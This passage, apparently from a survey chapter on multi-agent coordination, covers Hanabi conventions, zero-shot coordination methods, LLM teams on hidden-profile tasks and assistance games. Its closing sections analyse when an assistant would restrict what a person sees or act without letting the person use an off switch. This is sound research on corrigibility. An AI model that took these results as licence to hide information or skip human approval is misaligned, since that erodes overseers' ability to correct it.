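The deeper problem with private information flow is that its true value is zero for any set of separate policies, in any environment. An agent that acts separately chooses its action from its own history and current observation, perhaps with some private randomness. Once we know that history and observation, nothing its partner has seen can improve our prediction of the action. The estimates are positive because histories are large and samples are limited. The estimator extracts only part of what an agent's own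 history reveals about its action, and the partner's data supply some of the rest. The shuffled baseline doesn't correct this error, because shuffling also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own observations.

HAR shows how large such errors can be. Its true value is also zero for agents without memory, because they act on the current observation alone. But in the original Overcooked layouts, the HAR estimates for these agents were between 0.10 and 0.17. In four of the five layouts, they were higher than the estimates for agents with memory.

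The jump from 20% to 82% still reflects a real difference between the two games, but it doesn't measure how much the cooks need each other's information. The comparison of scores is sounder evidence, at least where memory helped. Memory helped on all 12 SMAX maps, so those maps reward agents for remembering. This is consistent with the success of blind policies in SMAC, because SMAX has different combat rules and a less exploitable opponent.

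### Varying only joint full observability

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of joint full observability. Moving from Overcooked to OvercookedV2 changes what each cook sees, but it also adds recipes and makes the game more random. Newer work varies other things or uses OvercookedV2 as it is. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) introduce STAT, an environment in which agents divide up tasks. They vary the size of the space and the numbers of tasks and agents, and find that teams with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in how they coordinate. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses Demo Cook Simple to test agents that can tell what their partner is attending to. It limits this signal to the area the receiving agent can see, so that the signal doesn't reveal the recipe. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026)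 includes questions on how OvercookedV2 differs from the original and what its six new layouts are.

A cleaner test would keep each agent's own view the same and change only what the agents could learn by combining their views. Suppose both cooks see the whole kitchen, but no indicator shows which of two recipes is wanted. Each cook has a private light that is red or green with equal probability. In one version, matching lights mean onion soup and different lights mean broccoli soup. In the other, the lights have nothing to do with the recipe. The recipe and lights are redrawn at random after every delivery, so feedback on the last dish doesn't help with the next.

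As with the two rescuers' coin faces, neither cook's own light reveals anything about the recipe in either version. Only the first version has joint full observability, so a pooled controller always knows the recipe there and earns 20 points per delivery. In the second version it has to guess, and because a wrong dish loses 20 points, it earns nothing on average. Separate cooks who don't signal earn nothing on average in either version. If one cook uses a counter to signal the colour of its light, the other can work out the recipe, but only in the first version. The difference between the cooks' scores in the two versions would measure how much of the jointly available information they use.

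Adding an idle observer that sees the recipe would give the second kitchen joint full observability without changing the cooks' best plan. If cooks trained with the observer's records then did better or worse than cooks trained without them, the difference would come from the training method rather than from a change in how the cooks should play.

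## How do agents coordinate when each knows something the others do not?

Two agents face two doors. A prize is equally likely to be behind either. Each agent gets a private signal that points to the correct door with probability 0.9, independently of the other's signal. The team earns 1 if both open the correct door, 0 if both open the wrong one, and −2 if they open different doors.

If each agent follows its own signal, both are right with probability 0.81, they split up with probability 0.18, and both are wrong with probability 0.01. The team's expected score is

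0.81 × 1 + 0.18 × (−2) + 0.01 × 0 = 0.45.

The best separate plan is for both agents to ignore their signals and always open the left door, which scores 0.5. A controller that pools their signals sends both agents to the same door. That door is right whenever both signals are right (probability 0.81) and half the time when they disagree (another 0.09), so the controller scores 0.9.

Each agent knows a lot about where the prize is, but this knowledge is useless unless it is very accurate, because agents who act on their own signals may make different choices. If each signal has accuracy p, following the signals is worth p² − 4p(1 − p), which exceeds 0.5 only if p is above about 0.91.

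If we remove one of the signals and show the other to both agents, the team has less information in total, but both agents can follow the same signal and score 0.9. So the agents had lacked a way to predict each other's choice.

Joint full observability doesn't give agents a way to coordinate. Suppose each agent sees one of the two coins in the rescue example, where the right action depends on whether the faces match. A controller that sees both coins always scores 1, but an agent that sees only one is right half the time, whatever rule it follows. The two agents therefore can't both be right more than half the time, and the best separate plan scores 0.5.

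### What both know that both know

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The standard illustration is the coordinated-attack problem, in which two generals on separate hills can win only if they attack together. They have no plan to attack yet, and they communicate by a messenger who may be captured.

Suppose general A sends "attack at dawn". A doesn't know whether the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A confirms that too. No number of confirmations is enough. If some exchange did work, there would be a shortest one. The general who sends its last message can't tell whether it arrives, and so attacks either way. The other general must then attack either way too, so the exchange would work without the last message and can't be the shortest.

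Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, the attack is common knowledge between them. Halpern's survey *A computer scientist looks at game theory* pairs this with another of their theorems, that if there is no limit on how long a message may take, its arrival can never become common knowledge. Together, the theorems imply that the generals never attack.

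A correct protocol for the generals must never let one of them attack alone, but a team that maximises its expected reward can accept a small risk of failing to coordinate. Suppose that in the two-door task, agent 1 sends its signal to agent 2 and the message gets lost with probability 0.1. Agent 1 follows its own signal, and agent 2 follows the message if it arrives and its own signal otherwise. The team's expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.855, and the agents end up at different doors 1.8% of the time. They never have common knowledge of what either will do, but the team still gets most of the pooled value.

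Some facts become common knowledge without any message. Two rovers under the same sky can agree beforehand to meet at the lander if the weather is clear and at the station if there is a storm. Goldman and Zilberstein had to exclude shared events like this from their result that independent agents can forget the past. Such events help with planning because they are common information, so both agents' rules can depend on them. But a shared signal raises the team's best value only if it carries information about what the team should do. For example, a coin toss seen by both agents leaves the value of the two-door task at 0.5.

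### Hints and plays as messages

When agents can see what their partners do, an ordinary action can also convey a message. Hanabi, in which each player sees every hand but their own, depends on this. A player can use a turn and a hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. A hint gives little literal information, and good players infer more from it.

Suppose Alice hints "blue" and the hint picks out a single card in Bob's hand. The team has already played the blue 1 and 2, so the blue 3 is the card it needs. Bob can see no other blue cards. The deck has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in every colour, so eight blue cards could be in his hand:

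- If Bob takes the hint literally, his card is a 3 with probability 2/8, or 0.25.
- If he assumes that Alice only hints at cards that the team will eventually play, he can rule out the two 1s and the 2, and the probability rises to 2/5.
- If they have agreed that a hint about a single card means "play it now", he can be certain.

Bob's reply is a message too. If he plays the card, Alice learns that he reads her hints the way she means them.

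Agents that train together can settle on much stranger codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair in which a "blue" hint tells the partner to play the leftmost card. A new partner who takes the hint literally learns only which cards are blue. If that partner then plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three fuse tokens, and a team that loses all three scores 0 (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022).

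### Training for partners one has never met

Researchers measure this problem by training several teams separately and then mixing their members. A team that trained together gets a self-play score, and a mixed team gets a cross-play score. The goal of zero-shot coordination is to do well in cross-play without any practice together.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, use a one-round game to show how the problem arises. Each agent picks one of three actions, and the team earns:

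| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent picks 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent picks 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents that train together learn to both pick action 1 or both pick action 2, and earn 2. Neither action has an advantage, so half the teams will learn each, and two agents from different teams will earn 0 on average. If every team learned action 3, agents from different teams would earn 1.

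Other-play, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, finds the third action by changing what the agents train for. It uses the symmetries of the game, which are ways of relabelling the states, actions and observations that leave the probabilities and rewards unchanged. Here the only one, apart from changing nothing, is to swap actions 1 and 2. In every training episode, each agent's labels go through a randomly chosen symmetry, so the objective is

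V_OP(δ) = average over symmetries φ₁, φ₂ of V(φ₁(δ₁), φ₂(δ₂)).

Under other-play, a team that always picks action 1 matches half the time and clashes half the time, for an average of 0. A team that picks action 3 gets 1, so agents trained with other-play learn to pick action 3. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of permuting the five colours. A code in which "blue" means "leftmost" breaks down in training, because what one agent calls blue may be red to the other.

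Other-play has two weaknesses. The programmer must know the game's symmetries, which are computationally hard to find, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. A game can also have several policies that are all optimal for other-play but don't work with one another.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes off-belief learning, a 2021 method that needs no list of symmetries. The method starts from a reference policy, such as acting at random, and learns a new one. Each agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had followed the reference policy, but plans ahead as if the partner will follow the new one.

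In a small signalling game, Alice sees a pet, which is a cat or a dog with equal probability. She can turn a light on or leave it off without losing any reward. She can also give up 3 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob then guesses the pet, for +10 if he is right or −10 if he is wrong, or bails out for 1. If Alice uses the light and Bob guesses, the team earns 10 when both take "on" to mean "cat", but −10 when Bob has learned the opposite code. Alice sees everything, so the game has joint full observability, and the only difficulty is agreeing on what the light means.

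Under off-belief learning, Bob assumes that Alice acted at random. He therefore learns nothing from the light, and because a guess is worth 0 on average, he bails out for 1. Alice expects this, so using the light would earn 1, the same as ending the game, while showing him the pet earns 10 − 3 = 7. She shows him the pet. This reasoning involves no arbitrary choices, so separate runs arrive at the same plan. In Hanabi, researchers repeat the procedure several times, using each new policy as the next reference, so that agents can gradually infer more from a hint than its literal content.

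Forkel and colleagues found that a much simpler change to ordinary training works even better in Hanabi. Training methods usually add a small bonus for entropy, the randomness of an agent's choices, so that agents keep exploring. They used a far larger bonus than usual and, after training, made each agent always take its most likely action. They prove that above some threshold, training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects every symmetry. (The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy stored as a table, not a neural network.)

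In the three-action game, the calculated threshold is a bonus weight of about 1.1, and in the runs it lay between 1.0 and 1.2. At a weight of 1.2, each agent picks action 3 about 44% of the time and the other two about 28% each, so taking the most likely action gives action 3. Below the threshold, a slight accidental preference for action 1 or 2 reinforces itself until it becomes a convention.

The table shows average Hanabi scores out of 25, first with the agents' own partners and then with strangers:

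| Training | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual entropy bonus (0.01) | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.09 / 0.32 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.35 / 24.30 | 24.48 / 24.47 | – | – |
| High entropy bonus (0.05, or 0.08 for five players) | 24.49 / 24.46 | 24.66 / 24.55 | 24.55 / 24.30 | 23.73 / 23.59 |

With the usual bonus, teams of four agents trained together play Hanabi almost perfectly, but teams of agents trained separately score close to zero. With the high bonus, agents trained separately play nearly as well as those trained together, and self-play scores barely fall. Conventions that only the original partners understand therefore add very little to the score in Hanabi.

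That isn't true of every game. If showing Bob the pet lowers the reward by 8 instead of 3, the best plan for strangers is still to show it, for 10 − 8 = 2. Forkel and colleagues found that training with an entropy bonus high enough to stop the arbitrary codes also made Alice prefer to end the game for 1, because Bob then acts too randomly to use the information reliably. Off-belief learning should still find the better plan, since its Bob reliably guesses right once he sees the pet. Results were worse in the memory game Yokai, where strangers did as well together as old partners only when the bonus was so high that neither group could play well.

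### When nothing in the game breaks the tie

All these methods work by removing arbitrary conventions, which helps only if a good plan remains without them. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play* describes a game where no good plan remains. Two agents see five cards and earn a reward of 1 if they privately pick the same one. If the cards' colours and positions are interchangeable, two strangers have no basis for choosing the same card and match one time in five.

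The MATE method lets each agent see where its partner is looking. Each agent's neural network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the image. The agent receives its partner's map from the previous step as an extra input. The training objective also rewards each agent for attending to the objects that its partner is about to attend to. Other-play's random relabelling prevents the agents from forming fixed preferences for a colour or position. The agents have seven steps to settle on a card before they choose.

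Over 48 training runs, agents trained the ordinary way scored perfectly with their own partners and at chance with strangers. Agents trained with other-play scored at chance with both. MATE scored 0.872 with its own partner and 0.823 with strangers. Without the relabelling, its score with strangers fell to chance, and without the training term or the partner's map, it did no better than other-play alone.

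MATE's agents have a communication channel that the others lack, so the card game shows the value of a channel whose meaning strangers can guess. It says little about which training method is better at the same task. The authors also tested MATE on two larger games, with 12 runs each. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents must load each apple together, and there are several equally good apples to go for. In OvercookedV2's Demo Cook Simple layout, only one cook can read the recipe:

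| Method | Foraging: own partner / stranger | OvercookedV2: own partner / stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.356 / 0.229 | 167.6 / 104.2 |
| MATE | 0.460 / 0.446 | 143.3 / 132.2 |

The gain is clear in foraging but less clear in OvercookedV2, where the high-entropy method scored 125.3 with strangers (standard error 14.4) and other-play scored 116.8 (standard error 10.9). The cooks' fields of view also overlapped for only 262 of the 400 steps, which limited how often attention could help.

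### Language models and "natural" conventions

A language model can play a new game by reading the rules, without training on it, and may already associate a light with a usual meaning. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether such associations help models coordinate with unfamiliar partners. In their version of the cat-and-dog game, showing Bob the pet reduces the reward by 5, so the safe plan earns 5. They told every model that it would play with independently developed partners.

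Most pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted no inherent reason to prefer either code, then turned the light on for a cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that a light naturally meant "dog". The two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe plan. Stronger models don't reliably do better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 show the pet more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

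Models can fail to coordinate even when told that their partner is a copy of themselves. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was the same model, it showed its partner the pet in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave its partner no information.

Words can help agents coordinate when they suggest only one convention. In one small card game, models that wrote their strategies as code nearly always matched the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2, in order, and scored almost perfectly with unfamiliar partners. Methods that can't use the words make a safe choice in that game and score lower. But order is unreliable. Some models put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they paired "cat" with "on". Others read "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they paired "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order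 also varies by language, since the German word for dog (*Hund*) comes before the word for cat (*Katze*).

To fix this, Hayler and colleagues gave every model the same written principles, which tell it to avoid any signal that could be swapped for an equivalent one. All the models then chose the safe plan in the cat-and-dog game. The principles lowered the failure rate of Grok 4.1 Fast in six of nine games and that of GPT-5.2 in five. They made results worse where agents had to develop a convention during play, because the agents kept choosing the safe option. Off-belief learning should have the same problem, since it also ignores any code that the partners have just worked out.

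### Teams that each hold some of the facts

Agents that can write to each other in English shouldn't need a code to share what they know. In a hidden-profile task, a format from social psychology, every member of a group gets some shared facts, which favour a wrong answer, and some private ones. The group can find the right answer only by combining all the facts, but no member knows which of their facts the others lack.

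In these tasks, as under joint full observability, the members' information together determines the answer. Members can also send messages without penalty, up to a limit on the number of turns. By Pynadath and Tambe's result, a team loses nothing if everyone reports everything.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. Seven shared facts make a town reached by a tunnel and a city reached by a bridge look better than a hill with a blocked trail. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these four facts rule out the town and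 the city, leaving the hill.

Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best team, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, which was 31 points below a single copy with all the facts. Human groups also did worse than fully informed individuals on three of the tasks, scoring 38.5% after discussion against 60.4%.

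To find out where the teams went wrong, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks:

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent states one or two important facts and a doubt about the leading option, then all decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reports all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

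When the models had all the facts, they combined them almost perfectly. They failed because they agreed early on the option favoured by the facts they all had, and never mentioned what each of them alone knew. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy only to 46.7% on three tasks. Discussion added 35 points for teams of three but less than 1 point for teams of seven, although the larger teams worked on different tasks.

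A moderator can also draw out facts that only some agents know. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that asks the agents for their beliefs after every message, then decides what kind of contribution to request next and from whom. For example, it can ask the agent that has spoken least for a fact nobody has mentioned. The controller doesn't answer the question itself. Across 12 models, average accuracy on HiddenBench was about 0.27 when agents took turns and 0.83 with the best controller, which used a fixed set of rules. Single agents with all the facts averaged 0.70.

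A fully informed agent's score is only a lower bound on the pooled value, the best score the facts allow, because a model can overlook facts in a long prompt. So teams that beat that agent haven't beaten the pooled value. The comparison is also somewhat uncertain, since all the controllers' scores are multiples of 1/45 and the baselines' aren't, which suggests that they come from different sets of tasks.

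### Splitting up real documents

HiddenBench consists mostly of short scenarios that GPT-4.1 wrote, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 could solve with all the facts. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, use contracts, tax cases, company filings, medical records and software instead. For each question they look for a minimal set of facts, such that all of them together settle the answer and removing any one leaves it open. They then compare three conditions:

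1. One model receives all the needed facts.
2. Each member of a team receives one of the facts. A coordinator questions the members one at a time and then decides.
3. The team has the same structure, but each member receives documents that contain its fact and has to find it.

In a payroll-tax question, for example, one agent either receives the fact that George was paid $5,012 or has to find it in a longer text. These are success rates for eight models on average and for GPT-5.5, the strongest of them:

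| Material | Eight models: all facts / split / split and in documents | GPT-5.5: the same |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts (CUAD) | 90.4 / 72.5 / 62.9 | 96.7 / 93.3 / 90.0 |
| Tax cases (SARA) | 63.6 / 37.2 / 8.1 | 93.3 / 91.1 / 22.2 |
| Company filings (FinDVer) | 59.2 / 25.4 / 17.1 | 86.7 / 86.7 / 63.3 |
| Medical records (MLCR) | 79.3 / 44.8 / 12.5 | 96.6 / 65.5 / 37.9 |
| Questions about code (SWE Atlas) | 49.2 / 34.8 / 8.2 | 84.4 / 43.8 / 25.0 |

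Across all 12 sets of material, splitting the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and having to find them lowered it by another 19.9. GPT-5.5 lost about 15 points from the split on average. It lost almost nothing on contracts, tax cases and filings, but about 41 points on code. Its measured loss is probably slightly too high, because Park and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly at least once with all the facts.

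Much of the loss in the third condition has little to do with teamwork. When GPT-5.5 received all the documents itself, it solved 40.0% of the tax cases and 31.0% of the medical cases, and the team solved more of the medical cases than that.

Park and colleagues found two ways in which pooling failed. One was that the coordinator asked members for only part of what they knew, although almost every member whose facts were needed did speak. On 59 finance problems, letting members take turns speaking about the whole problem did better than using a coordinator, by 17.8 points when each member had one fact and by 31.4 points when one member had all but one of the facts. The extra advantage of taking turns disappeared when the researchers replaced each of the coordinator's questions with a plain invitation to contribute.

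The other problem was too much talk from members with nothing to add. In the tax cases, Park and colleagues gave documents to members who had none of the needed facts and had all members respond at once. When they deleted those members' messages, left everything else unchanged and had the model decide again, the success rate rose from 21.2% to 68.9%. Pynadath and Tambe's result that sharing everything is best assumes that agents can ignore irrelevant information, which these models couldn't do.

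Training helped somewhat. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on financial questions, rewarded only the quality of the final answer, and let each member choose the next speaker. On new questions with teams of four, the average score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%, and the share of discussions in which every member spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%. However, the share of needed facts that members mentioned did not clearly increase.

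## What changes when only the person knows the goal?

In the teams considered so far, every member knows what earns a reward. A machine that works for a person usually doesn't, because people find it hard to write down exactly what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game in which a person and a machine share one reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. Researchers now usually call such games assistance games.

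### One player who sees everything

The person and the assistant both see the state of the world, s, and each other's actions. The reward is R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), where a_H and a_A are the person's and the assistant's actions and θ is the person's goal. The goal is drawn at random at the start and never changes, and only the person sees it. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal.

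If we count the goal θ as part of the state, the game is a Dec-MDP. The person observes (s, θ) and the assistant observes s, so the mapping J can return the person's observation. An observer who sees the full state but cannot act would also give a team joint full observability, but here the person can act, and the assistant can learn from those actions. The loss from sensing is zero, so any shortfall is a loss from separation.

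In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person and an assistant make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items. The assistant sees them and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49 and the person ignores the assistant's need to learn, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The assistant concludes that they prefer staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their items are worth 0.02 less, but the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50.

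In the best plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). This plan is worth 69.27 averaged over all goals. The team would get 69.28 if the assistant knew θ and 69.00 if the person always made what they liked best, so teaching removes almost all of the loss from the assistant not knowing θ.

If the person has too few ways to act, their actions can't fully reveal the goal to the assistant. Suppose there are four equally likely goals, each requiring a different action from the assistant, and the person can first take one of three actions. The assistant can then tell at most three goals apart, so it succeeds at most three-quarters of the time, while a controller with both agents' information always succeeds.

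### Planning over beliefs about the goal

In a general Dec-MDP, each agent builds up a history that the other can't see. Here the only private information is the person's knowledge of the goal, so the person can work out what the assistant believes about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use the coordinator method to turn the game into a single-agent POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where Θ is the set of goals. At least one optimal plan depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about the goal.

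When only the person knows the goal, the coordinator has many more options at each step. It picks an action for the assistant and a rule that assigns the person an action for each possible goal. With four goals and three actions, there are 3⁴ = 81 such rules. If the assistant also has three actions, the coordinator has 243 options, compared with nine for a pooled controller that knows the goal. With ten goals, the coordinator has 177,147.

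If the person's rule is deterministic, each action only eliminates the goals for which the rule gives a different action, and the remaining goals keep their relative probabilities in the assistant's belief. With four goals, the assistant can reach at most 15 beliefs from a given initial belief, one for each non-empty set of goals.

When the horizon is shorter than the number of states, planning is in PSPACE, by the same argument as for teams that share their observations one step late. It is also NP-hard, even if each player acts only once. Suppose the person's action is only a signal and each of the assistant's actions satisfies some of the goals. With k signals, a plan can use at most k of the assistant's actions, so the best plan uses the k actions that together satisfy the most goals. Choosing those actions is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard.

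*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the goal can change between rounds. The assistant sees only the person's action and the resulting reward. The paper gives efficient learning algorithms for both players. When both use them, the average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of rules would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP.

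### Letting the person's knowledge do the work

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the person's rules. Their planner works backwards from the last step, so when it considers an assistant plan, it already knows how the assistant will respond to each of the person's actions. The person knows the state and the goal. For each goal, the planner can therefore calculate which action is best for them:

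α(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ × max over a_H of Σ over s′ of T(s, a_H, a_A, s′) × α′(s′, θ).

Here α is the value of the assistant's plan, α′ is the value of the plan it will follow after seeing a_H, T gives the transition probabilities and γ discounts later rewards. With four goals and three actions, the planner makes four separate choices among three actions instead of comparing 81 combinations. This method fails in a Dec-MDP where no agent sees the whole state, like the one with the two meeting robots, because neither robot can choose a separate action for each state.

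Malik and colleagues tested the method on a cooking task. The person wants one of several recipes, and at each step both players add one of two ingredients or nothing:

| Possible recipes | Standard method | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 s |

The planner still has to consider many assistant plans, since each one specifies a response to every action the person might take. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe this kind of planning as intractable while a robot is running. They identify a class of games that can be solved faster. In these games, every goal has an action that sets it apart, so the assistant can learn the goal in one step.

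In one example, a robot helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. The first shape needs a block at the side next, while the second can take one at the side or on top. Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 0.25 and assumes that the person acts as if working alone, choosing equally often between the two placements if they want the second shape. If the person adds a side block, the probability of the first shape rises only to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4, so the robot goes on to build the second. A block on top would rule out the first shape, so a person who wants the first shape has no way to get it. A robot that expects the person to teach it infers that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, and builds the first.

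The assistant can also wrongly assume that the person is teaching. In Malik and colleagues' simulations, teams made the right recipe more than 90% of the time if the person taught, but only about 70% of the time if the person chose the best actions for someone working alone, and about 40% if such a person also made mistakes. A small pilot study found some signs that real people do teach, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

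Larger problems require approximations. Earlier experiments used at most around ten possible goals, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses about 10⁴⁰⁰. Its assistant learns to respond to a fixed model of the person, so the person can be treated as part of the environment and the assistant's problem is an ordinary POMDP.

### When the assistant limits what the person sees

All this assumes that both players see the whole world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) allows each player to have private observations, which makes planning NEXP-hard. Planning is NEXP-hard even if the players' observations together determine the state, because any two-agent Dec-MDP is an assistance game with only one possible goal. The original game is easier because the person knows everything the assistant knows, which joint full observability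 alone doesn't guarantee.

Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that shares the person's reward would ever restrict what the person sees. They define an action as interference if another action has the same effect on the world and the reward but gives the person a more informative observation. They find three reasons for the assistant to interfere.

When the assistant knows something the person doesn't, it can sometimes help by hiding information. Suppose a person wants to install one of ten versions of a program. The person's screen lists the available versions, but only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the computer. The team earns 1 if the person installs a version that is both available and compatible, and at least one such version always exists. If the assistant shows the full list, the person has to guess and succeeds about 53% of the time, assuming each version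 is equally likely to be available or not, and compatible or not. If the assistant hides the incompatible versions, the person always succeeds.

For a person who knows the assistant's policy, the shortened list is more informative than the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't withhold information, even if some of its individual actions do. The assistant doesn't need even individual actions that interfere if it has no private information or can send the person everything it knows. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

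The assistant may also want to learn what the person prefers. Suppose the person chooses between two computers, both built for ordinary processors, and getting their favourite is worth 1. The assistant will later choose between an ordinary and a graphics computer for them, and the right choice is worth 10. If the person simply picks their favourite, the assistant has to guess later, so the team earns 1 + 5 = 6 on average when all preferences are equally likely. If the assistant instead makes one of the first two computers look like a graphics computer, the person's choice reveals which type they prefer. The person then gets their favourite of the first two only half the time, but the team earns 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 on average.

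The person could reveal the same preference by agreeing on a code with the assistant, such as picking the first computer to mean "graphics", but Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. Messages from the assistant alone don't help, because the person has the missing information. If both can send messages, the person can state the preference and still pick their favourite, for a total of 11.

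The third reason is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses an option of value v with probability proportional to e^(βv), so mistakes are more likely when options are close in value. A person must choose between two command settings. One is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. With β = 1, the person earns

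½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86

with the manual. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, and the person earns 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93. A person who made no mistakes would earn 4 either way. Messages can't solve this problem, since neither player knows anything that the other needs to hear.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, where the assistant could hide some of them. If the person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four and effectively made the choice itself. With a more rational person, hiding products destroyed information that only the person had, so the best assistant hid fewer. They didn't test this with real people.

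### When the assistant acts without asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses an assistance game to study whether an assistant would let a person switch it off. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to approve the action or switch it off. Suppose switching off is worth 0 and the action is worth 4 or −2 with equal probability, but only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 2, because the person blocks the bad action.

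This works because the person knows everything the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each player private information. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and has a program to do it. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the program is written for one of the two. All four combinations are equally likely. The person knows only the computer's version, and the assistant knows only which version the program was written for. Running the program pays:

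| | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running it pays 0. The two observations determine the state, so the game has joint full observability, and a pooled controller would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The best plans for separate players are:

| Plan | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The assistant never waits, and runs only programs for 1.0 | 0.5 |
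| The assistant always waits, and the person approves only on 2.0 | 1 |
| The assistant runs programs for 1.0 at once and waits with programs for 2.0, which the person approves only on 2.0 | 1.75 |

If the assistant always waits, the person treats both programs the same way and is wrong about the program for 1.0 on either computer. They block it on 1.0, where it would earn 3, and approve it on 2.0, where it loses 1. The assistant does better by running that program without asking, and the loss from separation is then 0.25.

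Free messages recover that 0.25, but whether the person gets to use the off switch depends on who can send them. If the assistant can say which program it has, the person can make every decision and the assistant can always wait. If the person can say which version the computer runs, the assistant can make every decision and never wait. Both arrangements earn 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant's observations add no information about the state beyond what the person's observations provide, some optimal assistant always waits. They also prove that if the person's observations add nothing to the assistant's, some optimal assistant never waits.

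Giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less. Consider a variant with three computer versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two types of program. If the person sees only the first digit of the version, the optimal assistant always waits and the team earns 1. If the person sees the full version number, the team can earn 4/3, but only if the assistant runs one type of program without asking. Allowing more communication can have a similar effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

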